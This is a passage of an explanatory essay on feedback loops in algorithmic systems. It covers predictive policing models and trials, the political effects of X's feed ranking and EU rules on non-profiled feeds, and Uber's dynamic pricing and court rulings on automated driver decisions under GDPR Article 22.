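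The correction keeps a record from one district with a probability equal to the other district's share of patrols. Both districts now gain 0.024 records a day. The original surplus of 20 records remains, but its effect shrinks as records accumulate. Once each district has gained 100 records, the split is about 53 to 47, and after 1,000 it is 50.5 to 49.5. But the software discards records of 52 per cent of the crimes that officers discover. Another version keeps every record but gives it less weight the more often police visit the place, a method that survey statisticians have used since the 1950s.

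The uncorrected urn does worse when the true rates differ. With rates of 10 and 11 per cent, Ensign and colleagues prove that the second district eventually gets all the patrols, when its fair share would be 52 per cent. This can happen very slowly. On a rough calculation for the average case, starting from 50 records each, the second district would hold two-thirds of the records only after about 150,000 new ones. With rates of 10 and 20 per cent, its share passes the correct figure of two-thirds after 200 new records and reaches 90 per cent after about 4,400. Software that discards old records, as PredPol's does, gets there sooner. With the correction, the district with twice the crime gains records twice as fast, whatever the current split, so its share of patrols settles at two-thirds.

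Calls from residents weaken the feedback loop because they come from both districts, wherever the officer is. If the rates are again 10 and 20 per cent, and reports count as much as discoveries, the busier district ends up with 73 per cent of the patrols. Without the calls it would get 100 per cent, and the correct share is 67 per cent. Some error remains because discoveries still follow the patrols. If the true rates are equal, residents' reports gradually remove the false 60 to 40 split completely.

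All this assumes that residents of both districts report crime at the rate it happens. Ensign and colleagues concede that considerable evidence contradicts this assumption, and that their correction might fail without it. The correction adjusts for where officers went, but it cannot account for crimes that go unreported because people distrust the police too much to call them.

They also tried the correction on the Oakland data. The area with the most drug records had 609 and a randomly chosen area had 7, although estimated drug use was only about 1.6 times as high in the first. Patrols allocated in proportion to estimated use would have gone to the first area 61 per cent of the time. The uncorrected urn, using only crimes that officers discovered, sent them there every time. The researchers then ran PredPol's algorithm through 300 simulated years. Patrol shares varied wildly between runs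 without the correction, but with it they stayed around the right figure, though they were still noisy. A police force could apply the correction without the vendor's help, because it only changes which records go into the algorithm.

### Forecasts that their own data cannot refute

The same problem can appear wherever people act on a forecast. A bank that expects a customer to default may charge more interest, which makes default more likely. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) call such predictions performative and distinguish two things people might mean by a good model.

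D(θ) denotes the data that appear when model θ is in use. The model θ is performatively stable if no other model has a lower average error on D(θ), so retraining on those data returns the same model. It is performatively optimal if no other model θ′ has a lower average error on D(θ′) than θ has on D(θ). The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that neither property implies the other in general.

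Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a coin whose chance of landing heads depends on the forecast. Suppose the chance is 60 per cent when the forecast is 50 per cent, and rises by a fifth of a point for each extra point in the forecast. A forecast of 62.5 per cent matches the true chance exactly, so it is stable. A forecast of 66.7 per cent is more than three points too high, because the true chance becomes 63.3 per cent. Yet its average squared error is slightly lower, at 0.2333 against 0.2344, because the higher forecast makes the coin more lopsided and therefore easier to predict.

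So even the optimal model is best only at prediction. A patrol model could reduce its error by concentrating recorded crime in fewer places, which is not what people want from a police force.

The paper shows that repeated retraining settles on a stable model close to the optimal one if the data respond only weakly to the model and the error measure is well behaved. The urn with two equal districts doesn't meet these conditions, because its records change as much as the forecasts do. Any split is stable there, whether 60 to 40 or 70 to 30. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) states that a stable predictor's optimality "cannot be refuted on the basis of the data that it induces".

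Data can also entrench a system this way. Suppose another firm offers the police a model that correctly estimates a 50 to 50 split in crime between the two districts, and the department tests both models on next month's records. The records split 60 to 40, as the old model predicted, so the old model scores better. The department can still switch, but the obvious test favors the old model, and each further month of records will seem to confirm that result. To correct this, the department needs data that don't depend on the forecasts, such as surveys of victims or the results of some patrols sent at random.

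### The Los Angeles trial

The best counter-evidence is a field experiment that Mohler and colleagues ran in three divisions of the Los Angeles Police Department between November 2011 and January 2013, for a total of 510 days across the divisions. Each day the software and a police analyst separately chose twenty squares on a map, and a random draw decided which map officers received. The officers didn't know there were two kinds of map.

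Across the tests, the software's squares contained 1.4 to 2.2 times as much crime as the analysts'. The tests included two divisions in Kent, England, where officers never received the maps, so patrols could not have made those forecasts come true. In Los Angeles, crime fell by 7.4 per cent at the average level of patrol with the software's maps and by 3.5 per cent with the analysts' maps. The smaller drop was not statistically significant, and the estimates were too imprecise to show that the software did better. If patrols deter crime, the loop also contains negative feedback that the urn model leaves out, because a district with more officers has less crime to record.

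Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018), in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, compared arrests on the software's days with arrests on the other days. The proportions of black, Latino and white people among those arrested did not differ significantly (p = 0.70, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference at least this large 70 per cent of the time). Inside the mapped squares, there were about twice as many arrests on the software's days, 326 compared with 169 after an adjustment for unequal numbers of days. The paper attributes this to higher crime in those squares. Arrests per reported crime were about the same on both kinds of day in two divisions and lower on the software's days in the third.

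The headline result is weaker than it looks because only about 6 per cent of arrests on the software's days took place inside the squares, so the main comparison mostly covers arrests elsewhere. Inside the squares, arrests of black people rose from 82 to 182, of Latinos from 67 to 112 and of white people from 20 to 32. The difference between groups could easily be due to chance (p = 0.40), and part of it is because arrests rose most in the division where most of those arrested were black. But with numbers this small, the trial could have missed a real effect.

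The comparison was with hotspot maps that the analysts drew themselves. If both methods sent officers to neighbourhoods that the police already watched too closely, the arrests would look alike under both. Brantingham and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell whether the arrests were biased to begin with, and that they did not measure stops and searches.

A more basic limit is that the trial couldn't have detected a feedback loop that built up over months. The two kinds of day alternated at random, and each morning the software learned from the records of both. Any distortion that Monday's patrols added to the records was still there on Tuesday, whichever map the officers got, so the loop would have affected both sides of the comparison.

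A strong feedback loop was unlikely anyway, because the trial targeted burglary, car theft and theft from cars, which victims usually report. Brantingham and his colleagues say pessimism may be warranted for software that uses arrests or crimes that police pursue at their discretion. *This Is a Story About Nerds and Cops* (Wang, 2017) notes that Brantingham had an interest in the outcome because he co-developed PredPol, but this caveat goes against that interest. It also fits the results of the Oakland simulation and the urn model. The types of crime a department enters into the software probably matter more than the algorithm it buys.

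### Forces that stopped, and a ban that leaves the maps alone

In a 2014 survey of American police departments, 38 per cent said they already used predictive policing and 70 per cent expected to within two to five years. But Motherboard's *Minority Retort* reports that Oakland turned down predictive policing software, and nearby Richmond and Milpitas ended their contracts with PredPol. Officials there doubted that predicting crime would help to prevent it. Kent Police stopped using PredPol in 2018 for much the same reason. In 2020, Los Angeles dropped it, citing the cost, and Santa Cruz, one of the first cities to try it, banned predictive policing.

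These exits show that a police force can stop using the software without much trouble, but the records are harder to give up. An analyst who replaces the program starts with the same files, including every crime that officers found because the program had sent them there.

Police have also used data to predict which people might be involved in violence, a practice that European law now restricts. In 2013 a Chicago police commander visited Robert McDaniel, a 22-year-old with no violent record, to warn him against committing crimes. He was on a "heat list" of about 400 people whom the department's analysis had linked to possible future violence. Since 2 February 2025 the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that assess the risk of a person committing a crime solely from profiling or personality traits. The ban does not cover systems that support a human assessment already based on objective, verifiable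 facts about a criminal activity. Those systems count as high-risk and fall under separate rules, including one on human oversight.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* warn that forecasts from historical crime data may reinforce biases, but add that the Act does not ban crime prediction as such. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* lists forecasts for areas of a city as outside the ban, provided they involve no profiling of individuals. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #25* gives the same interpretation of the guidelines. Area-based forecasting software, which has the best-documented feedback problem, is therefore still legal under this article.

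The British government is expanding police use of AI. In January 2026 the Home Office announced that it would invest £115 million in PoliceAI, a programme for all 43 police forces in England and Wales, according to a campaign group's event page, Open Rights Group's *Safety Not Surveillance London Townhall* (2026). The programme aims to speed up investigations and reduce paperwork, which could free up 3,000 officers, according to IBTimes UK's *PoliceAI* (2026). Using AI for these purposes need not create a feedback loop between patrols and crime records.

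A newer American practice might create the same feedback loop as these patrols, with people in place of districts. In September 2026 Techdirt's *predictive policing* page relayed an investigation by 404 Media, which found that Border Patrol units analyse people's financial activity and pass the results to local police, who then stop drivers they do not suspect of any specific crime. The loop would form if what the police find helps to select the next drivers.

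### Who decides where the patrols go

The police department sets the goal when it chooses which crimes to count. The developers also shape that goal through technical settings. Mohler and colleagues say they chose the 365-day window subjectively and made the squares the size of a city block in one Los Angeles division.

The program picks the twenty squares, but officers and commanders can ignore the map, and officers decide whom to stop. This gives people more say over each case than they have in share trading, but it does little to control the feedback loop. An officer in a flagged square sees real crimes there but cannot see those that went unrecorded elsewhere. To notice that the records are distorted, someone has to compare them with outside evidence, which is not part of an officer's or commander's job.

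The police department and elected officials have the right to change or retire the system. The department can end the contract, and the officials can ban the product.

Residents are in the weakest position. A person stopped by police can challenge the stop in court, but may never learn that the officer was on that street because of a forecast. To avoid the patrols altogether, residents would have to move house. In *Demand Limits on Police AI*, the British civil liberties group Liberty calls for stronger protections, including a named person accountable for every AI-assisted decision and enough information for those affected to challenge it. These demands suit a case like McDaniel's better than a patrol map. When police send extra officers to a whole neighbourhood because of a forecast, each resident can contest only their own stop, and winning that challenge does not by itself change the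 records used to make the next map.

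## Social media feeds and what happens when they are switched off

Social media users can often turn off the ranking system and see posts in chronological order, whereas people on a heavily patrolled street can't opt out of the patrols. Feeds are therefore a good place to test whether switching off a feedback system undoes its effects. In the best experiment so far, on X (formerly Twitter) in 2023, turning the algorithm on shifted some users' political opinions, while turning it off for other users had no comparable effect. If this means that the shift is hard to reverse, laws that rely on an off switch will be less effective than they seem.

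### How a feed learns

A chronological feed shows posts from the accounts a user follows, newest first. An algorithmic feed adds posts from other accounts and ranks everything by predicted engagement, the chance that the user will like a post, reply to it, share it or linger over it. Suppose a platform counts a like as 1 point and a reply as 10. A holiday photograph with a 20 per cent chance of a like and a 1 per cent chance of a reply scores 0.3. An angry post about immigration with a 5 per cent chance of a like and a 6 per cent chance of a reply scores 0.65, so it ranks above the photograph. If a reply counted as only 1 point, the photograph would rank higher.

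The software records how the user responds, and the platform retrains the model on those records. These forecasts are performative, like the patrol forecasts, because nobody can click on a post that the feed never shows. According to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* (November 2026), the more a user interacts with one type of content, the more of it the feed recommends. The Commission is concerned about "rabbit holes" of videos on sadness, isolation or body image.

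Follows create a slower feedback loop than clicks. A click affects the next few rankings, but a followed account stays on the user's list until she removes it, and the chronological feed draws on the same list. Suppose she follows twenty accounts that each post five times a day, then follows five more that the algorithm showed her, each of which posts twenty times a day. If she switches the algorithm off, half of the 200 daily posts in her feed will still come from accounts it introduced.

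### The X experiment

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, ran their experiment without X's cooperation, which was possible because X let users choose between an algorithmic tab, "For you", and a chronological one, "Following". The polling company YouGov recruited Americans who used X at least several times a month. Of these, 76 per cent were on the algorithmic feed, the default, and 24 per cent were on the chronological one. The researchers randomly assigned everyone to one of the two feeds and paid them $2.50 to stay on it for about seven weeks and complete a second survey. The final sample was 4,965 participants. About 85 per cent said they had kept to their assigned feed always or most of the time.

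Random assignment split each starting group in two. The effect of switching the algorithm on was therefore measured among the 1,206 people who began on the chronological feed, and the effect of switching it off among the 3,759 who began on the algorithmic feed. These were the averages at the end, in per cent.

| Outcome | Chronological throughout | Switched to algorithmic | Algorithmic throughout | Switched to chronological |
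|---|---|---|---|---|
| Republican policy priorities | 37.8 | 42.5 | 43.3 | 44.3 |
| Trump investigations unacceptable | 19.6 | 25.2 | 23.4 | 22.4 |
| Anti-Zelensky sentiment | 33.4 | 40.9 | 41.0 | 40.2 |
| Follows a conservative account | 8.0 | 11.7 | 9.8 | 10.0 |

Switching the algorithmic feed on made people 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that matter to Republicans, such as inflation, immigration and crime (95 per cent confidence interval 0.7 to 8.7). They were 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable (0.8 to 10.2), and 7.4 points less likely to have a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky (1.8 to 13.0). These intervals range from almost no effect to a large one. Because a study with many outcomes can find an apparent effect by chance, the researchers also combined all the questions about policy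 and current news into one index. It shifted 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction (0.04 to 0.21), a small change that would rarely occur by chance if the feed had no effect (p = 0.004).

Switching off changed the same three outcomes by 0.9, −1.0 and −0.8 points, and none of these changes was statistically significant. Neither switch detectably affected party identification or affective polarisation (how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than the other one), and those estimates were precise and close to zero. The opinion changes seem to have come from Republicans and independents, while Democrats' opinions barely changed, but the sample was too small to compare the groups reliably.

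Some participants also installed a browser extension that recorded the first 100 posts in their algorithmic and chronological feeds. Compared with the chronological feed, the algorithmic feed showed 58 per cent fewer posts from news organisations and 27 per cent more from political activists. It also showed about 20 per cent more conservative posts and 3 per cent more liberal posts.

### Why the off switch might fail to undo the change

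Gauthier and colleagues think the accounts people chose to follow explain much of the asymmetry. The algorithm showed people conservative activists, and some people followed them. Those accounts would have stayed in their feeds after the algorithm was switched off. People switched to the algorithm were 3.7 percentage points more likely to follow at least one conservative account (0.5 to 7.0).

The extension provides better evidence because it recorded each person's chronological feed even if they had been using the algorithmic one. Seven weeks on the algorithm changed even the supposedly neutral chronological feed, where the share of posts from conservative accounts was 9.0 percentage points higher (2.6 to 15.5) than for people who had never switched.

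However, the follow result is based on only 556people from the chronological group who shared their account names, so a gap of 3.7 points amounts to about ten people. The gap is also smaller than the shifts in opinion, so new follows can't easily explain all of those shifts. The posts probably persuaded some people directly, and nobody knows how long that effect lasts once the posts stop.

A larger gap in the argument is that the researchers never switched the algorithmic feed on and then off for the same person. Nature Asia's press release *X's algorithm may influence political attitudes* (2026) states that the effects persist "even after users return to a chronological feed", but the experiment didn't observe that. It compared people who moved from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one with different people who moved the other way.

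Those who began on the chronological feed had chosen it over the default. They were slightly older, more often white and college-educated, and more likely to use X for hard news (73 per cent, against 68). Perhaps they pay more attention to political posts, so any change in their feed affects them more. Switching the algorithm off would then do little for everyone else, who were never very responsive. Gauthier and colleagues reweighted the two groups to match on the characteristics they had measured, and the asymmetry remained. But they concede that unmeasured traits, such as a desire for control, could still explain part of it. Belén Laspra of the University of Oviedo raised the same problem in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), while calling the study rigorous.

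The asymmetry is unlikely to be just noise. For the combined index, the reported p-value implies that the data rule out a reversal of more than about 0.03 standard deviations, or a quarter of the effect of switching the algorithm on. The table also gives some evidence that the effect lasts. After seven weeks, people who had switched to the algorithm had about the same average opinions as those who had used it all along, as would be expected if the long-term users' opinions had shifted in the same way earlier. The groups differ in other ways, though, so the match could be partly a coincidence.

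But Twitter introduced its algorithmic feed in 2016, so many of the people on the chronological feed in 2023 had probably used the algorithm before. If its effects never faded, switching them back to it should have affected them less. Either the effects do fade, or the ranking had changed enough since they last used it to have new ones.

There is good evidence that X's algorithm shifted some opinions, reasonable evidence that it changed which accounts people follow, and weak evidence that those opinions would last if users switched back to the chronological feed. A better test would move a random group of users from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one, then move a random half of them back seven weeks later.

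### The Meta study and what it could not detect

Before the X experiment, the leading evidence suggested that feed algorithms had little effect on politics. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) moved consenting Facebook and Instagram users to chronological feeds for three months around the 2020 American election. These users spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political and untrustworthy content on both, and less uncivil content on Facebook. Polarisation, political knowledge and other key attitudes did not change significantly.

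The Facebook study only switched the algorithm off, because its users started on the default feed. Its result would look the same whether the algorithm had never influenced anyone or had influenced them years earlier with lasting effect. The X experiment shows that the second explanation is possible, but doesn't show that it is true of Facebook, a different platform with a different mix of politics. The two studies agree more than their headlines suggest, because X's algorithm didn't affect polarisation in either direction.

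Gauthier and colleagues point to experiments in which people deactivated their Facebook accounts. Deactivation reduced political polarisation in 2018. In 2020 it lowered self-reported net votes for Trump, though that result missed the threshold the researchers had set in advance. These findings are consistent with the idea that the accounts people follow matter, since deactivation removes those accounts as well as the ranking. But it also frees up time and removes everything else on the site, which could also explain the effects.

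Switching off algorithmic curation may still have effects that surveys of individuals can't detect. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) estimates how a political debate would look if users instead saw posts from the accounts they already reshared. In this modelled scenario, engagement falls but spreads more evenly across those accounts, and the debate as a whole becomes less segregated.

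### The off switch in European law

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires platforms with more than 45 million users in the EU to offer at least one version of each recommender system that doesn't use profiling. *Two investigations commenced into Meta, in respect of Facebook & Instagram* (2026), from Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, describes a profiled feed as one that learns from what a person likes, interacts with or spends time on. A chronological feed meets the requirement, as would a list of the week's most popular posts. Users must be able to reach the option directly and easily, and platforms may not use manipulative designs to steer them away from it. The Act doesn't make the non-profiled feed the default.

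Meta offered a non-profiled feed on Facebook and Instagram, but returned people to the profiled feed when they reopened the app or moved to another section. The Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom sued, and in October 2025 the Amsterdam District Court ordered Meta to preserve the choice for Dutch users. According to *Ineffective by design* (Fabbri, 2026), Meta said the changes would take at least six to twelve months, but it made them for about 96 per cent of users in three months.

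In March 2026, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal upheld the order in *Meta Ireland vs Bits of Freedom* and doubled the maximum penalty to €10 million, which Meta would reach after 100 days of non-compliance. The judges did not decide whether Meta had broken the DSA, because Meta had withdrawn its objections on that point to argue them in separate proceedings. They also did not rule on a complaint that the non-profiled version lacked essential functions, because Bits of Freedom had attached no claim to it. A platform could therefore keep the switch visible but make the non-profiled feed worse. Meta has appealed to the Dutch Supreme Court.

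The problem is probably not confined to the Netherlands or to Meta. Coimisiún na Meán opened its investigations in May 2026, and EDRi (2026), a European network of digital rights groups, has complained that YouTube's non-profiled option is counter-intuitive and hard to reach. Official audits may not catch such faults. *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026) quotes auditors who confirmed that Facebook's control was available and easily accessible, but criticises the audits for overlooking how users experience it.

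Little public information exists on how many people use these options. Fabbri reports that in August 2025 the Commission was still seeking outside experts to find out how often users switch. The 24 per cent in the X experiment is one of the few available figures, but it comes from active American users who had the two feeds on neighbouring tabs. Use of optional tools can be far lower. KGI's *Measuring Risk* (2026), from an institute at Georgetown University, reports that Meta correctly projected that 99 per cent of teenagers would not use its opt-in "take a break" features.

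### Feeds from other people, and feeds ranked by values

An off switch lets users choose between the platform's ranking and almost no ranking. Bluesky, a smaller rival to X, lets outsiders supply the ranking. When a user opens a custom feed, Bluesky sends her identifier to a server run by the feed's creator, which returns a ranked list of posts. *Paper Skygest* (2026) describes one such feed, which academics built to recommend research papers. The feed has more than a thousand daily users.

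That is unusually popular. Zhou, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Middleware for Feed Recommendation in Practice*, collected data on 88,302 custom feeds. Only 49,069 had any likes, which the researchers used as a stand-in for subscriptions. The median among those was three likes, and just 121 feeds had more than a thousand. All the feeds together had about 1.32 million likes, so even if every like came from a different person, only about 4 per cent of the 31.8 million active accounts in the data would have liked one. Actual use could be higher, since people can use a feed without liking it. Bluesky is also shrinking. According to The Desk's *Bluesky experiences cooling period after catering to progressive viewpoints* (2026), its app had 10.4 million monthly users in June, down 27 per cent in a year.

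Zhou and colleagues also interviewed 24 feed creators. Most used simple keyword rules, and few had the technical skill to build anything more powerful. The creators were largely unpaid hobbyists and lacked the detailed data on user behaviour that Bluesky has. In 2024 a single outside tool, SkyFeed, hosted 85 per cent of all custom feeds. Users could choose from thousands of feeds, but most depended on this one volunteer-scale service, so the power to rank posts was less dispersed than the number of feeds suggests.

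Another approach keeps the platform's ranking but changes what it rewards, since what people click on is often not what they say they want. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025) reviews a comparison of Twitter users' algorithmic and chronological feeds, in which the algorithm favoured emotional posts and hostility towards opposing groups. Users did not necessarily say they preferred these posts.

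*The Ranking Effect* (2025) describes a tool that uses a language model to classify posts so that people can reorder their feeds by any of 78 values, such as wisdom or usefulness. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) reports an experiment in which 141 participants tried to pick out the version of their own X feed that had been ranked by a given value. This tests whether a value control makes a visible difference, which is easier to achieve than getting people to keep using it.

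Reordering can affect attitudes too. Gauthier and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which Piccardi and colleagues used a browser extension to move posts expressing partisan hostility or anti-democratic attitudes up or down in X feeds. This influenced affective polarisation, which switching the whole algorithm on or off had left unchanged. Targeting one kind of post may work better than switching the whole algorithm. But these extensions can only rearrange posts that the platform has already selected, and X could block them or change its site so that they stop working.

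### Why an early choice differs from a late one

Two people with the same chronological setting can have very different feeds. Someone who chose it on her first day found accounts to follow without recommendations, while someone who switches after two years keeps the follows she picked up from them, and perhaps opinions and friends as well. She can remove an account with a click, but few people will review several hundred, and unfollowing a friend can damage the friendship. The effects of past recommendations can therefore become entrenched through her tastes and social ties, even if the platform doesn't hide the switch.

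She might object that she chose to follow those accounts because she liked them, and that there is no reason to treat her tastes from two years ago as her real ones. The objection is fair, and a good argument against deleting the follows for her. It also means that a late switch is a poor test of what she would have chosen without the algorithm. If she tries the chronological feed, finds it much the same and goes back, the algorithm may have helped to produce that result.

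New users who choose a chronological feed at the start will find it empty because they follow nobody, so they need some source of suggested accounts. Bluesky's "starter packs", lists of accounts put together by other users, at least let them choose whose suggestions to use. For people who switch later, a platform could record which follows came from its recommendations and offer to remove them. It is still unclear whether either approach would preserve more choice. Celia Díaz Catalán, a sociologist at the Complutense University of Madrid, told Science Media Centre Spain that the X study provides no information about people new to the platform.

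Whenever a user switches off engagement ranking in their own feed, it doesn't change what other people post. Zhou and colleagues cite research showing that engagement ranking pushes creators to shape their posts for the algorithm, so a user who opts out still reads posts written to rank well. Experiments that switch off ranking for a few thousand people miss this effect because the rest of the platform stays the same.

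### Who controls a feed

The platform sets the goal by deciding which responses count and how much, and it can do this without telling anyone what it intends. X's algorithm may have favoured conservative posts because the company wanted it to or, as the computer scientist Walter Quattrociocchi suggested to Science Media Centre Spain, because those posts happened to be engaging. The experiment can't show which explanation is right. European regulators have begun to challenge the goal. In July 2026 the Commission made a preliminary finding that Instagram and Facebook were addictive by design. It wanted Meta to make its recommender "less engagement-oriented", according to Slaughter and May's *Meta joins TikTok in the Commission's crosshairs over addictive design*, which adds that the DSA neither defines nor explicitly bans addictive design.

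The model decides only which post comes next. A user can override the model in her own feed if the platform keeps her setting, but only the platform can halt it for everyone. The platform can also change the algorithm at any time, even halfway through an experiment, without telling the researchers. Courts and regulators can order changes, though the Dutch case shows how much effort it takes to make one setting persist in one country.

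Users can contest a feed in more ways than residents can contest a patrol map. In the EU, users can complain to a regulator, and groups like Bits of Freedom can sue on their behalf. A Bluesky user can drop a custom feed and keep everyone she follows, but leaving Facebook to escape its ranking is harder because it also means leaving friends behind.

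## App-based work and the right to a human decision

A driver who dislikes how Uber's software manages her work can switch off the app as easily as a Facebook user can, but she then stops earning. European law gives people in her position a right that feed users lack, to insist that a person make some of the most serious decisions. How well this protects them depends on what that person does before approving the software's output, and the evidence on this is mostly discouraging.

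Algorithmic management is the use of software for managers' tasks, such as assigning work, setting pay, judging performance and dismissing people. About 43 million people in the European Union work through apps, according to *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026). Many drive or deliver food, and others clean, care for patients or translate.

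### How an app manages its workers

A ride-hailing app can record where a driver is, which trips she accepts, how often she cancels and how passengers rate her. It uses these records to choose her next offer and its price, and sometimes to suspend her. It then records how she responds. Because her behaviour is partly a reaction to the app, it is hard to learn much about her from the records.

Deliveroo's old booking system in Italy could turn one missed shift into a lasting disadvantage. Riders booked shifts in advance, and those with the best scores chose first. One score fell when a rider missed a booked shift, and another rose when he worked at busy times. A rider who missed a shift had to choose later, when the busy shifts he needed to rebuild the second score might already be gone. In 2020 a court in Bologna ruled against the system because, as Simet and Bacciarelli report, it cut riders'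 access to shifts even if they had been ill or on strike. The system also failed the tracking condition of meaningful human control, since it didn't respond to a rider's reason for being away.

Workers also adapt to rules that may not exist. *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (Binns, Stein and colleagues, 2025) quotes an Uber driver who worried that the system might be holding back trips after two refusals, and so thought it safer to accept the next one "whether it suits me or not". Drivers in a dozen countries told Human Rights Watch that they accepted unsafe rides because refusing might lower their ratings. A company that looks only at its acceptance records will conclude that drivers are content with these trips.

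### What happened when Uber changed its pay formula

Uber's British drivers used to receive a fixed share of each fare, 80 per cent at first and later 75. In early 2023 Uber introduced dynamic pricing, which sets the passenger's price and the driver's pay separately for each trip. The calculation uses the place, the time, the chance of a cancellation and other factors that Uber doesn't disclose. Drivers could no longer see what the passenger had paid, and Uber barred them from asking.

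Binns and colleagues used data protection law to get round this. They worked with Worker Info Exchange, an organisation that helps drivers use their legal right to a copy of their own data. Through it, 258 drivers supplied records of more than 1.5 million trips between 2016 and 2024. The table gives their average pay before costs such as fuel, adjusted for inflation.

| Pay per hour | Year before dynamic pricing | Year after | Change |
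|---|---|---|---|
| Counting all the time a driver was available | £22.20 | £19.06 | −14% |
| Counting only time driving to or carrying a passenger | £37.01 | £35.91 | −3% |

The rows differ because Uber doesn't pay for waiting. Together, they imply that drivers spent about 60 per cent of their available time on paid work before the change and 53 per cent after it. Longer waits therefore account for most of the fall. Of the 114 drivers with records for both years, 93 earned less per hour and 21 earned more.

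Uber says it still keeps about 25 per cent on average, and the data support this. But an average of percentages can stay the same while Uber keeps more money. Suppose it takes 10 per cent of a £10 fare and 40 per cent of a £40 fare. Its average share is 25 per cent, but it has kept £17 out of £50, compared with £12.50 under the old flat rate of 25 per cent. Binns and colleagues found that Uber's share did tend to rise with the fare, and that the amount it kept per hour of driving rose from £8.47 (2020 to early 2022) to £11.70 (2023 and 2024). Part of that rise may be inflation.

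Drivers also complained that they could no longer guess what a trip would pay. To test this, the researchers trained a statistical model on one year's trips and used it to predict pay in the next. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than guessing the average. The model trained on 2021 trips scored 0.84 for 2022. The model trained on 2022 trips scored −54 for 2023, so using the old patterns had become far worse than guessing the average. The model trained on 2023 trips scored 0.89 for 2024, so the new formula can be learned, at least by someone with more than 60 facts about each trip and the pooled records of many drivers, which no single driver has.

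The study can't show that dynamic pricing caused the fall in pay. Passenger demand and the number of drivers were also changing, and drivers who sign up with a campaigning organisation may have had more trouble with Uber than most. The finding that Uber's share now varies from trip to trip is reliable because it follows directly from the payment records. The longer waits may have more to do with recruitment than with pricing. Uber also influences recruitment, and because it pays nothing for waiting time, it has little reason to stop adding drivers.

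### The word "solely" in Article 22

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. When a company relies on the contract or consent exception, the person can still demand human intervention, give her side and contest the decision.

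The word "solely" leaves a loophole, and Cloisters' *CJEU's first ruling on Article 22 GDPR* notes that it had long worried lawyers. A company could pay someone to click "confirm" on every result and then claim that a person had made the decision.

Four drivers whom Uber had removed for alleged fraud tested this in the Dutch courts. Uber replied that its software only detected suspicious patterns and that a specialist team then investigated. It said two members of the team had to agree before it closed an account. In 2021 the Amsterdam District Court accepted this explanation as proof of meaningful human involvement, according to the law firm De Clercq. On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal rejected it for three of the four drivers.

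According to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, the fourth driver lost because Uber had interviewed him before closing his account, which made it plausible that a person had really made the decision. In the other three cases, Uber could not explain how its staff had influenced the outcome, and the court saw no evidence that anyone had contacted the drivers. WageIndicator's *April 2023* summary adds that the court had no examples or figures for cases in which the team in Kraków had talked to a suspended driver before deciding. Uber had not shown that the review was much more than "a purely symbolic act".

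Metikoš (2023), in *Leg het me nog één keer uit* ("Explain it to me one more time"), sets out the standard behind these rulings, which comes from guidelines by Europe's data protection authorities. The reviewer must have the power and the competence to change the decision. A company that relies on its reviewers therefore has to show what they did, and a written protocol is not enough.

The appeal court also ruled that companies must disclose the factors behind fully automated decisions and roughly how much each one counts, and that trade secrets don't justify withholding everything. Uber was slow to comply. Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023) records that in October the court ordered it to pay €584,000 in penalties, plus €4,000 for each further day of delay.

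Metikoš objects that the court limited this right to fully automated decisions. If a reviewer does some real work but relies heavily on a fraud score, the driver loses both the protection of Article 22 and the right to learn how the score works. Oddly, she would be entitled to more information if the software had dismissed her by itself.

The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) narrowed the gap eight months later in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). A lender had refused someone a loan because of a poor score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated a number and that the lender made the decision. The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023), this was the court's first interpretation of Article 22.

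By the same reasoning, a fraud score that a platform's staff almost always follow could count as the decision, even if a person signs it off. But SCHUFA and the lender were separate companies, so a court would have to extend the reasoning to a platform that both calculates and uses the score. The court would also have to decide how much reliance is "strong", which is hard without knowing how often staff depart from the score.

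The Dutch data protection authority has since applied Article 22 to Uber on a much larger scale, fining the company €824,990,000 in August 2026 over events between 2018 and 2022. The EDPB's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* traces the case to complaints from 171 French drivers. Uber's software had suspended drivers for suspected fraud or low customer ratings and, if the ratings stayed low, removed them permanently. *Automated decisions* (2026), from the French regulator CNIL, refers to a "complete absence of human intervention".

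Uber has appealed. In Sterling's Reuters report, *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, the company says that it never automated permanent removals, that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief, and that it removed only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. The last figure supports a reasonable argument about the size of the fine, but it leaves out temporary suspensions, which also stop a driver's income. The EDPB reports that Uber has ended the violations.

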